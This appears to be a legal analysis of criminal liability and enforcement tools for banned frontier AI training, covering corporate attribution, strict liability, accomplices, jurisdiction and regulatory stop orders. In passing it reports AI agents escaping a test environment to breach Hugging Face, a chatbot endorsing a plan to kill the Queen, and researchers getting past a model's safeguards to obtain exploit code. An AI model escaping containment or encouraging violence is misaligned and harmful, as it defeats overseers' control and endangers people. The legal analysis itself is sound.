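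Prosecutors could try several ways round this. One is to treat the agent as a tool. A person who gets a child to steal for him is guilty of theft, and *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) discusses applying this "perpetrator-via-another" rule to AI. But the rule requires that somebody used the agent to commit the crime. OpenAI's staff had asked the agents to hack test systems, which the company was entitled to allow, so the staff had no criminal intention that a court could extend to Hugging Face.

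Prosecutors could also call the company an accomplice, but *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) points out that an accomplice is guilty only if somebody else committed the crime, and a program can't commit one. Similarly, a participant noted in the *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) that an employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee committed a wrong, which often depends on what the employee intended.

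Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, gives an example from before AI agents. A man told a chatbot on the Replika app that he planned to kill the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." He was later caught with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook thinks that if a person had written the chatbot's messages, a court would probably have convicted that person as an accessory. But the judge reached no conclusion about the chatbot's guilt and did not focus on Replika's liability.

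Some scholars have proposed making AI systems legal persons so that the law can hold them responsible. Shruti Rajagopalan argues that this would not help, according to Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). The law has treated non-human entities such as companies and Hindu idols as persons for centuries, but each had human officeholders whom a court could question or prosecute. An AI agent may have nobody in that position. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a list of factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person. The law firm Jones Walker explains that the proposal would then attribute the conduct to identifiable people or institutions, such as developers, deployers or users. This might work for compensation, but in a criminal trial an engineer could object that he never had that intention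 himself.

As of early December 2026, no authority in the United States or Australia appears to have announced a criminal inquiry into the Hugging Face breach or a separate incident involving a Medicare portal. Investigators often keep inquiries secret, so one may be under way. But the wording of the hacking offences would give a prosecutor good reason to hesitate.

S. 5493 would make such a case easier to prove because it forbids developing or possessing a system with certain hacking abilities. The prosecution would have to show that the developer was reckless about what its model could do, but not that anyone was reckless about Hugging Face. A company that was testing its models' hacking skills would find it hard to claim that it had never considered whether they could hack.

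### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin accept that today's AI systems have no intentions in the human sense and argue that the law should stop looking for them. They compare AI programs to agents who act on someone's behalf and create risks for others. They would have courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, the people who design and use an AI program would instead have to meet a standard of reasonable care. If the law already demands more than that, as it does from someone managing another person's money, the higher standard would apply to AI as well, so nobody could reduce their legal duties by replacing an employee with a program.

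Ayres and Balkin base their justification on the reason for requiring a guilty mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a person can be convicted of making threats only if he had some awareness that others could take his words as threats. Otherwise people might keep quiet for fear of breaking the law by mistake. A program has no liberty to protect and does not fear prosecution, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to apply this rule to it.

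Under this approach, liability for the Hugging Face incident would depend on whether OpenAI took reasonable care to keep its agents inside the test environment, which a court could determine from engineering records. Each incident would also make it easier to hold developers liable, since after July 2026 no developer could call an escape unforeseeable.

The approach is less convincing for crimes. An engineer who could go to prison has liberty at stake, even though the program does not, and she may well avoid useful work for fear of a mistake. Ayres and Balkin develop their proposal through defamation and copyright, where a company usually pays money. A court that applied the proposal to a hacking offence would convict people of an intentional crime for carelessness. A legislature could avoid this by creating a separate offence of failing to contain an AI agent, with a lower sentence.

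### The case for strict liability

Strict liability would remove the question of what the developer was thinking. Instead, as *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) explains, the law presumes that the conduct is blameworthy. The argument for extending them to frontier training has four premises:

1. A forbidden run could seriously harm people who had no say in it.
2. The developer can control that risk better than anyone else.
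3. Prosecutors often can't prove what a developer knew, so a law that requires fault will let some guilty developers go free.
4. Only a few large companies train frontier models. They do so by choice, and they can afford either to take great care or to do something else.

If all four are true, supporters conclude, the law should punish the developer for the run itself.

The first premise has some support in civil law, since American courts apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. The premise is weaker for a ban with a compute threshold, because most training runs slightly above the threshold would harm nobody.

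The second premise depends on how the legislature defines the offence. If the offence is exceeding a compute limit, a developer can count FLOP and stop in time, so strict liability would convict an innocent company only in odd cases, such as when a meter is faulty. But if the offence is training a model that has a banned ability, such as hacking, the developer can't be sure that its model won't learn it. According to Krook, who applies the argument to AI agents, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody has enough control over a machine that acts unpredictably to be fairly blamed for it. Under strict liability for abilities, the only safe choice would be not to train. People who want to stop all frontier training may not object to that, but then they should propose banning it openly.

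The third premise is true, but it supports a negligence standard just as well. Under that standard, the prosecution also would not have to prove what the head of research was thinking, and a developer that took reasonable care would not be guilty.

The fourth premise is a good answer to the charge of unfairness for companies, because a company that makes billions from frontier models can accept the occasional undeserved fine as a cost of business. It is a poor answer for an engineer who faces 20 years in prison.

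The difference between fines and prison also affects over-deterrence. Suppose that, despite every precaution, a run has a 3% chance of producing a forbidden ability, and the authorities always find out. A fine of £5 billion adds an expected cost of £150 million, which a company might accept for a model worth £2 billion. Few executives would accept a 3% chance of a long prison sentence for any salary, so they would cancel even runs whose benefits far exceeded the risk. Supporters can reply that a model which escapes control could do far more harm than cancelling any product would, and that the ban is meant to create a wide margin of safety.

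Courts are reluctant to combine strict liability with prison, but they sometimes do. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found a rifle that had been modified to fire automatically. The owner said it had never fired automatically while he had it. The offence carried up to ten years in prison and the statute did not mention the owner's state of mind, but the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew of the features that made the rifle a machine gun. A developer that didn't know its model could hack would rely on this case. English courts have been stricter about weapons. In *R v Deyemi* (2007), the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men who had a stun gun and said they thought it was a torch.

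For many regulatory offences, Canadian courts use a compromise in which the prosecution proves only the conduct, and the defendant escapes liability by proving that it took all reasonable care. This is negligence with the burden of proof reversed. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 1985 that a law cannot combine imprisonment with liability that allows no such defence. The compromise would suit a large developer, which has the records to prove what it did, better than a junior engineer who has lost access to them.

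Krook proposes strict liability offences for developers whose agents cause public harm or systemic risks. By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's bill would protect developers that publish their safety protocols.

A ban could require a company that exceeded a FLOP limit to pay a fine regardless of what it knew, but allow a person to be imprisoned only if prosecutors proved at least recklessness. If Congress wants to allow prison without proof of fault, it will have to say so clearly, because after *Staples* an American court would probably read a statute that doesn't mention the defendant's mental state as requiring proof that the defendant knew what the model could do.

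## Which people and companies could be held liable?

Only people can go to prison, and a frontier training run involves hundreds of them, most of whom never see the whole project. Suppose a London company carries out a banned run. A junior engineer writes the software that feeds text to the chips, a research lead chooses the data and the size of the model, the chief executive approves the plan, and the board votes for a £3 billion budget. A venture capital fund supplied much of the money, an American parent company owns most of the shares, and a cloud company rents out the chips. Prosecutors would need a legal basis for charging each of them, as well as the London company itself.

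### How does a company become guilty?

A company has no mind, so there must be a rule for whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. Under English law, traditionally, only those of a few people did. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packets on the shelf, because the manager hadn't checked. Tesco had a defence if the mistake was the fault of "another person" and the company had taken proper care. The House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among hundreds was another person, because only people at the top, such as directors, counted as Tesco.

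This identification rule protects large companies most, because their directors are furthest from the work. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, but the manslaughter case against its operator collapsed because prosecutors could not show that anyone senior enough was personally guilty. In 2018 a judge dismissed fraud charges against Barclays over money it raised during the 2008 financial crisis. The alleged offenders included the chief executive, but the board had kept the final decision to itself, so even he didn't count as the bank for that purpose.

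Parliament widened the rule in 2023 for economic crimes such as fraud and bribery. A company is now guilty of one of these crimes if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running the company or a substantial part of it, which would normally include the head of a research division. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, extends this rule to every offence. An AI ban would need the extension because training a forbidden model is not an economic crime. Under the extended rule, the research lead's recklessness would probably be enough to convict the London company, whereas prosecutors would otherwise have to prove that a director was reckless.

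ControlAI's draft of the UK bill has no attribution rule of its own. It defines "executive or senior decision-making authority" much as the 2023 Act defines a senior manager, but uses the definition only to guide sentencing.

American federal law makes it much easier to convict a company. A company can be convicted of an employee's crime if the employee was acting within the scope of the job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. The Supreme Court accepted this rule in 1909, in a case where a railway's assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates on sugar shipments. The employee doesn't have to be senior, and the company can be guilty even if it had forbidden the act. In 1972, for example, an appeal court upheld Hilton's conviction after a purchasing agent at one of its hotels, against his instructions, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute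 to a local tourism association.

Some American courts also add together what different employees know. Suppose one manager at the London company knows that the run uses 50,000 chips, another knows it will last 60 days, and an engineer knows each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. None of them alone can tell that the run will total about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, just above a limit of 10^26. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the judge told jurors that a bank knows the sum of what its employees know, and the appeal court approved. Other courts have been sceptical, particularly when the prosecution must prove intent, not just knowledge. English courts have generally refused to combine employees' knowledge this way, so a developer in England would lower its risk of liability by keeping its teams apart.

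### Routes to each participant

| Participant | Main route under the UK draft | What the prosecution would find hardest to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer | Taking part in the company's offence (section 22) | Very little, since she has to prove her own defence |
| Research lead | Reckless development (section 7) | That a reasonable expert would have stopped |
| Chief executive | Section 7, or partial responsibility under section 22 | That she did more than approve a budget |
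| Board member | Partial responsibility under section 22 | How he voted and what he had read |
| Investment fund | Facilitating development (section 7) | That the money was for this run |
| Parent company | Facilitating development (section 7) | That the parent acted, and not only its subsidiary |
| Cloud supplier | Facilitating development (section 7) | That someone senior realised what the customer was doing |

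The research lead is the easiest person to hold liable, because he made the technical decisions and his messages will usually show why. The chief executive and the directors could say that they left those decisions to experts. British statutes often make a director guilty if the company committed the offence with the director's "consent or connivance". The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 adds "neglect", which can cover a director who should have asked questions and didn't.

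Section 22 of ControlAI's draft goes further than either formula by making an individual guilty of another person's offence if they are "wholly or partly responsible" for it. If six directors vote for the £3 billion budget and one votes against, the six are arguably partly responsible, even if the board papers never mentioned the size of the model. The director who voted against is probably not liable, unless he later helps carry out the plan.

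However, the section covers only an "individual", which in the draft excludes companies. Prosecutors could use it against a partner in the venture capital fund, but not against the fund, the parent company or the cloud supplier. To convict any of those, they would have to use section 7, which applies to any "person", or the general law on helping with crimes.

### Section 22 and the junior engineer

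The second route in section 22 is the most worrying. An individual is guilty if she "participates in the carrying out of activities which constitute or contribute to" someone else's offence. The section specifies no state of mind, so once the prosecution has proved that the London company broke the law, it has to show only that the engineer worked on the project. The same wording could apply to a technician who repairs the cooling system.

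The draft's defence joins its three conditions (no intention, no reasonable way of knowing, and all reasonable steps taken) with "and", so the engineer must meet all three. These conditions also apply to activities that only "might" contribute to an offence.

Suppose an employee thinks she is working on an office assistant. In the sixth week, a colleague tells her that the model has broken into a practice network. She emails her manager, who says the lawyers are dealing with it, and she keeps working for two more weeks. She may meet the first condition, because she never wanted the model to hack anything. She fails the second from week six at the latest, because she knew then that the work might be contributing to an offence. She may even have failed it on her first day, because the condition says "might" and anyone who works at a frontier developer has read warnings that its models could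 become dangerous. Her email may not satisfy the third condition, since a prosecutor could argue that she should have refused to continue or told the police.

An engineer who resigned in week six would be better off, but her earlier work would still have contributed to the run.

It makes sense to require all of the conditions, because if any one were enough, a chief executive could avoid liability by showing that she never intended to break the law, however careless she had been. But she can order tests, read the results and stop the run, whereas the engineer can do little except complain or leave.

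Prosecutors probably wouldn't charge someone so junior in most cases, and judges would have to consider her role when sentencing her. A court might also reduce her burden of proof to an evidential one, as the House of Lords did for members of banned organisations. But she would have to take the job without knowing any of this, under a statute that allows a life sentence.

The engineer is also likely to be the prosecution's best witness, and section 22 gives her a reason to keep quiet. ControlAI tries to offset this with a whistle-blowing scheme that would grant immunity "from prosecution under this Part". The scheme is in Part 4 of the draft, but the offence of developing superintelligence is in Part 2, so the immunity, read literally, would cover obstructing an inspector but not working on the training run. A court might interpret it more broadly, but few engineers would want to rely on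 that. Parliament could correct the reference with a short amendment. It could also limit section 22 to people with senior decision-making authority, which the draft already defines, and rely on the ordinary law of complicity for everyone else.

### Which decision-makers and funders does S. 5493 cover?

The US bill seems to target more senior people. Tom's Guide reports that prison sentences apply to certain company decision-makers and to "unaffiliated individuals". Reason, discussing the same penalties, refers to "policymakers" at federally chartered AI companies. "Unaffiliated" presumably means working outside such companies, as would someone who trains a forbidden model with a few friends on rented chips. A junior engineer at a chartered company does not obviously fall into either group.

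If prison is a risk only for their superiors, engineers can report a violation without confessing to a crime. This may be part of the reason some of them support the bill. The Los Angeles Times reported endorsements from current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself.

The bill also forbids anyone to "fund" a system with a precursor characteristic, as Reason reports. A venture capital fund that pays for a particular training run is clearly at risk. A pension fund that buys shares in a listed AI company from another shareholder gives the company no money, so a court would probably find that it had not funded the system. Cases between these two are harder. For example, if a fund invests $2 billion in a company with ten projects, one of them illegal, it will argue that its money went to the other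 nine.

A court could ask what an investor knew and what it could control. If the investor agreed to pay the company another $1 billion for finishing a model above the legal limit, it can hardly claim that it didn't care about the model's size. A fund with a seat on the board would also find it harder to claim that it didn't know, because its representative receives the board papers.

### Aiding, encouraging and supplying

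Even if a law doesn't mention funders, someone who knowingly helps with a crime can usually be convicted of it. In England, an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime and must know the facts that make it criminal (*R v Jogee*, 2016). The Serious Crime Act 2007 also covers a person who believes that an offence will be committed and that his act will assist it, even if the offence never takes place. Prosecutors charged Mark Hankinson, the hunting official, under a part of that Act that requires intention, and lost because they did not prove that he had meant to encourage or assist an offence.

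Suppliers are easier to convict if an ordinary employee noticed the problem. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1958), a weighbridge operator at a colliery told a lorry driver his load was nearly four tons over the legal limit. The driver said he would take the risk, and the operator gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The High Court upheld the Coal Board's conviction for aiding the offence, although the Board gained nothing from the extra weight. A cloud company is in a similar position if its billing system shows that a customer has passed 10^26 FLOP and it keeps supplying chips. But since the Tesco case, prosecutors would probably also have to show that someone senior at the cloud company knew, unless the senior manager rule applied and a senior manager was involved.

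When American courts decide whether a supplier conspired with a customer, they look at how unusual the sale was. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to treat merchants as members of a conspiracy for selling sugar, yeast and cans to people who made illegal spirits. Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, the Court upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine by post than his patients could have needed. Renting out a thousand AI chips is more like selling sugar, which has many innocent uses, but filling an order for 100,000 chips from an unknown company with no customers is closer to the morphine sales, which had no plausible innocent purpose.

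Under ControlAI's draft, a cloud company could be guilty even if it didn't know that a customer was developing superintelligence, because section 7 also covers recklessly "facilitating" that development. Suppliers would respond by questioning large customers closely, which is presumably what the drafters want. Suppliers might also turn away small laboratories whose business is not worth the legal risk.

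A parent company is not responsible for a subsidiary's crime just because it owns the shares. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a civil case about a polluted chemical site, the Supreme Court held that a parent is directly liable only if it took part in running the facility. An American parent takes part in the training run if it lends its engineers to the London company or chooses the size of the model, but not if it only collects dividends. Developers could therefore put risky projects in a thinly funded subsidiary while the parent keeps the money and does little to supervise the work.

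### The responsible corporate officer

Under American food and drug law, executives can be convicted of violations they did not know about. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a small company had shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs. The jury convicted its general manager, Joseph Dotterweich, but not the company, although he was not personally involved in the shipments. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four because he shared responsibility for the business process that led to the offence.

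The later case *United States v. Park* (1975) defined the rule more carefully. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in an Acme warehouse in Baltimore, wrote to him, and found more evidence of rodents on their next visit. Park said he had passed the matter to subordinates, but he was convicted and fined $50 on each of five counts. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because the prosecution had to prove only that his position gave him the power to prevent or correct the violation and that he had failed to do so. An executive who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defence.

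If the rule applied to AI training, the chief executive in the example could not escape liability by not reading the safety forecast. Prosecutors would prove what her job was and that the violation occurred. She could still argue that she had been powerless to prevent the violation, for instance because engineers had hidden the training run from her.

Courts have accepted this rule largely because the penalties are low. A first offence under the food and drug law carries at most a year in prison, and most convicted executives have served no time. In 2016 an appeal court voted 2–1 to uphold three-month sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company behind a large salmonella outbreak. One judge in the majority stressed that the DeCosters had been negligent. Courts would probably overturn a 20-year sentence imposed on the same basis, and S. 5493 apparently doesn't allow one,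 since its criminal penalties require at least recklessness. Congress could add a lesser offence for executives who had the power to stop a banned run and didn't.

### Failure to prevent

Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone who performs services for it pays a bribe to win business for it, unless the company had "adequate procedures" to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone senior knew about the bribe. The company has to prove that its procedures were adequate, which it can do with training records, audits and contracts.

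The offence took effect in July 2011, and by the end of 2023 prosecutors had obtained only about four convictions and ten deferred prosecution agreements, under which a company pays a penalty and the prosecution is suspended. But the sums were large. Rolls-Royce agreed to pay about £500 million in 2017, and the gambling company Entain agreed to pay £585 million in 2023.

Small companies have done worse in court. Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, discovered and reported bribes by its managing director. It argued that a firm its size did not need an elaborate anti-bribery policy, but a jury convicted it in 2018. By then it had stopped trading and had no money, so the judge imposed no punishment.

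A later offence, failing to prevent staff from helping others to evade tax, took effect in September 2017. The tax authority brought the first charge under it in August 2025, against an accountancy firm in Stockport. Since September 2025 large organisations have also been liable for failing to prevent fraud, but there appear to have been no convictions for that offence by early December 2026. Such investigations usually take years, so the lack of convictions doesn't yet show that the offence has failed. Supporters would add that the 2010 Act led thousands of companies to write anti-bribery policies, which don't appear in court statistics.

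These offences work much better for getting money from companies than for punishing the people involved. Two engineering firms, Sarclad and Güralp Systems, settled bribery cases with prosecutors, and juries then acquitted every individual charged in those cases. An individual facing prison has more reason to fight the charges than a company that can end the matter by settling.

Parliament could make a developer guilty of an offence if an employee, contractor or subsidiary carried out a banned training run for its benefit, unless the developer had reasonable procedures to prevent this, such as keeping a running total of FLOP that an independent auditor checks. This would remove much of the advantage of using a thinly funded subsidiary. The offence would not cover a cloud company whose customer carried out a banned run, because a customer who rents chips does not perform services for the cloud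 company. Parliament would need a separate offence for cloud companies that fail to prevent the use of their chips in a banned run.

### What if the run takes place abroad?

Section 38 of ControlAI's draft covers a training run if a substantial part of the steps involved, including organisational ones, takes place in the UK. Nobody commits an offence "solely by reason of activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom".

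Suppose the chips and engineers are in Malaysia and only the chief executive is in London, where she approves the plan and holds a weekly video call. It is uncertain whether she has committed an offence. The prosecution would say that nothing could have happened without her approval, so it was a substantial part of the organisational steps. The defence would reply that her approval was only one of thousands of steps in the project. If she approved the plan and held the meetings in Kuala Lumpur instead, she would probably have committed no offence, even though she is British, lives in London and runs a British company.

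The draft is stricter with people abroad who direct a run inside the UK. The court must treat a person as engaging in activities in the UK if they direct, control or "materially influence" those activities there, and it may consider decisions on governance, approval, funding and staff. An executive in California who orders a run in Manchester is therefore covered. This provision could also help prosecutors pursue the American parent company and the investors, because "engaging in activities" is the conduct that section 7 forbids. On that reading, a foreign fund that materially influenced the run would be as guilty as if it had carried out the run itself. The fund's lawyers would argue that the provision concerns territory and only determines where an offence takes place, and a court might well agree.

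Other British laws apply to what people and companies do abroad. Under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, a British national or a company registered in the UK commits an offence by making a chemical weapon anywhere in the world. Under a rule like that, the chief executive would gain nothing by flying to Kuala Lumpur. The failure-to-prevent offence in the Bribery Act also covers foreign companies that do part of their business in the UK, wherever the bribe was paid. Airbus is registered in the Netherlands and has its main office in France, but in 2020 it reached an agreement with British prosecutors over bribery in Malaysia, Sri Lanka and three other places outside the UK.

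Tom's Guide reports that the American ban applies to superintelligence developed in the United States and that the bill calls for international agreements to deal with the rest of the world. American courts presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless Congress clearly says it does. The ban on funding might still apply to an investor in New York who pays for a training run overseas, because the payment takes place in the United States.

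A rule based on nationality can change behaviour without a trial. In October 2022 the United States restricted its citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chip production in China. Within days ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for printing chips, told its American staff to stop serving customers there. But people can change nationality. Gerald Yin, who founded a leading Chinese maker of chip equipment, was an American citizen when the rule took effect and has since become a Chinese citizen.

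A wider statute would also not bring a defendant who is abroad to court. Countries normally extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. If Britain banned frontier training and the United States did not, an American executive who directed a training run in Manchester could stay in California, and the British authorities could act only against the chips, staff and bank accounts in the UK.

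## What could a regulator do without waiting for a conviction?

A frontier training run can finish in weeks, but a contested prosecution of a large company takes years. In the Barclays fraud case, for example, the Serious Fraud Office began investigating in August 2012 and brought charges in June 2017, and a jury acquitted the last three executives in February 2020. In those seven and a half years, a developer could have completed more than 90 consecutive 29-day training runs.

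Regulators in many other fields can order a company to stop before a court decides whether it is guilty.

### The Macrory review and civil sanctions

In 2005 the British government asked Richard Macrory, a professor of environmental law, to examine how regulators punish businesses. His final report, *Regulatory Justice* (2006), found that regulators relied too heavily on criminal prosecution. Because prosecution was slow and expensive, they often let a breach go with a warning, and when they did prosecute, the fine could be smaller than what the company had saved by breaking the law. Macrory recommended letting regulators impose civil sanctions themselves, with a right of appeal to a tribunal, and keeping prosecution for the most serious cases.

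Parliament responded with the Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008. It lets ministers give a regulator the power to fine a business, order it to repair damage, accept its binding promise to put things right (an enforcement undertaking), or order it to stop an activity (a stop notice). To impose a fine, the regulator must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that the business committed an offence, which is the same standard as for a conviction. To issue a stop notice, the regulator need only reasonably believe that the activity involves or is likely to involve an offence, and that it is causing serious harm or poses a significant risk of it.

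The Environment Agency received these powers in 2010 and has used them mostly to accept promises known as enforcement undertakings. An undertaking might suit a developer that exceeded a FLOP limit by accident. The developer could offer to delete the model and pay an independent auditor to measure the compute used in its next training run.

### Stop notices and injunctions

The Environment Agency can also close a landfill site under separate rules. In November 2024 it issued a closure notice to Walleys Quarry in Staffordshire, which had to stop accepting waste. The notice worked quickly, but the agency issued it only after people living nearby had complained for years about the smell of hydrogen sulphide. The operator went into liquidation three months after the notice.

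A stop notice under the 2008 Act would be poorly suited to a training run. The Act refers to serious harm to human health, the environment or consumers' finances, and an unfinished run harms none of them, so officials would have to predict what the finished model might do. A ban with a compute limit could avoid this problem by allowing a notice whenever a breach of the limit is likely.

A regulator can ask a court for an injunction, which doesn't require a prosecutor to prove a crime. In October 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) learned that the messaging company Telegram was about to distribute a new digital currency, for which investors had paid $1.7 billion. The SEC considered this an unregistered sale of securities. It obtained a temporary restraining order about three weeks before the distribution deadline and a preliminary injunction in March 2020. Telegram abandoned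 the project that May.

American courts normally grant a preliminary injunction only if the applicant is likely to win the case and would otherwise probably suffer irreparable harm. They also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a government agency must meet the same test unless Congress has clearly said otherwise. The government could use a company's own schedule to show that a training run was likely to exceed a FLOP limit. Irreparable harm would be harder to show, since many runs slightly above the limit would hurt nobody.

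### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

The most drastic stop order on an AI model so far was issued under export law. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter barred all foreign nationals from using both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, and did not explain the security concern in detail. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic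 had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. At 12:25 the next morning, about seven hours after the letter arrived, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were offline.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will obtain the item. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign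 military intelligence* (2026)).

The department had often sent private letters of this kind about chip sales to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of software as outside export controls. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked this power.

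Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that access to a model may eventually give away much of the technology through distillation. A foreign laboratory can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The essay therefore questions whether the possibility of distillation should make access an export.

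The factual basis was also in dispute. Amazon researchers had gotten past some of Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders could check it, since some of the models came from competitors. The administration held that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

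Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June for Mythos 5 and a list of approved organisations. He withdrew it on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also agreed to proactively look for security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to a DW report citing a letter seen by Reuters.

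An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide, so the department's reading of "export" may remain untested in court.

Much of the criticism concerned secrecy. The government did not publish the letter, which became public only after Bloomberg obtained a copy. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. He denied that a phone call had prompted it. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies (S&P Global (2026)). Other members of Congress had asked whether the department had followed the public notice process for identifying an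 emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)).

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the order frightened other developers into asking permission. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. Kessler seemed content with this effect, telling the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

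An export order would not reliably stop a training run. It could bar foreign researchers from handling the model's parameters, which would badly disrupt a company that employs many of them. But a team of only Americans could finish training the model in an American data centre and use it in-house.

### Seizing the chips

Officials could stop a run more directly by seizing the equipment. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash while investigating the smuggling of AI chips to China.

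In the United States, officials can take property through civil forfeiture without a conviction. To seize it, they usually need a warrant based on probable cause, which is a much lower standard than proof. To keep it, they must show that the property is more likely than not forfeitable under the law. In January 2012 the authorities seized the domain names of Megaupload, a file-sharing service accused of large-scale copyright infringement, and froze its money. The service closed the same day. Its founder, Kim Dotcom, was still fighting extradition from New Zealand in 2025.

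The chips in a frontier training run often belong to a cloud company that doesn't know what its customer is doing. American federal law generally lets innocent owners get seized property back. The government could avoid a dispute over seizure by leaving the chips where they are and ordering the company to lock the customer out.

ControlAI's draft of the UK bill provides for forfeiture only after a conviction. The court would then have to order the destruction of everything forfeited, unless investigators needed it as evidence. Hardware could be forfeited as well as the model, and the draft makes no exception for innocent owners. If 100,000 chips cost $30,000 each, a court that applied the section literally would have to order the destruction of $3 billion of equipment that might belong to a company nobody had charged. A judge would probably look for a way to avoid this, since the European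 Convention on Human Rights protects property. Parliament could limit the destruction to the model and its copies.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete AI models in several cases. It can act against practices that are deceptive or unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

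| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | A photo app misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | The photos, and models developed with users' photos |
| WW and Kurbo (2022) | A weight-loss app collected data from children without their parents' consent | The data, and algorithms derived from it |
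| Rite Aid (2023) | Facial recognition in its shops wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | The images, and models derived from them |

All three companies settled, so these cases don't show how the FTC would fare against a developer that fought the order in court. The orders also came late. Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition in 2020, more than three years before it agreed to delete anything.

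The FTC could not order a developer to delete a model just because it was too large. It might have a case if the developer had deceived people, for example by falsely promising customers that it would never train above a certain size. A ban could give its own regulator the power to order deletion even if the developer had deceived no one. The developer would then lose roughly what it had spent on the training run. At $3 an hour per chip, renting 100,000 chips costs $7.2 million a day, so deleting the result of a 29-day run would waste about $209 million.

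The FTC made Everalbum confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. This requirement gives an honest company a strong reason to search its backups. But an official can't confirm by inspection that no copy exists, so a dishonest company could keep one on a few hard drives.

### Emergency powers in the bills

Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would let officials stop AI systems in an emergency. Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). ControlAI's draft also contains two such powers.

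| Power | When officials can use it | Can it stop training? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After an incident | No | No limit stated |
| UK draft, section 26 | A past, present or likely breach, and a material risk of contributing to superintelligence | Yes | Any period the notice specifies |
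| UK draft, section 29 | A precursor skill at or near a level that threatens UK security | Yes | Up to six months, renewable |

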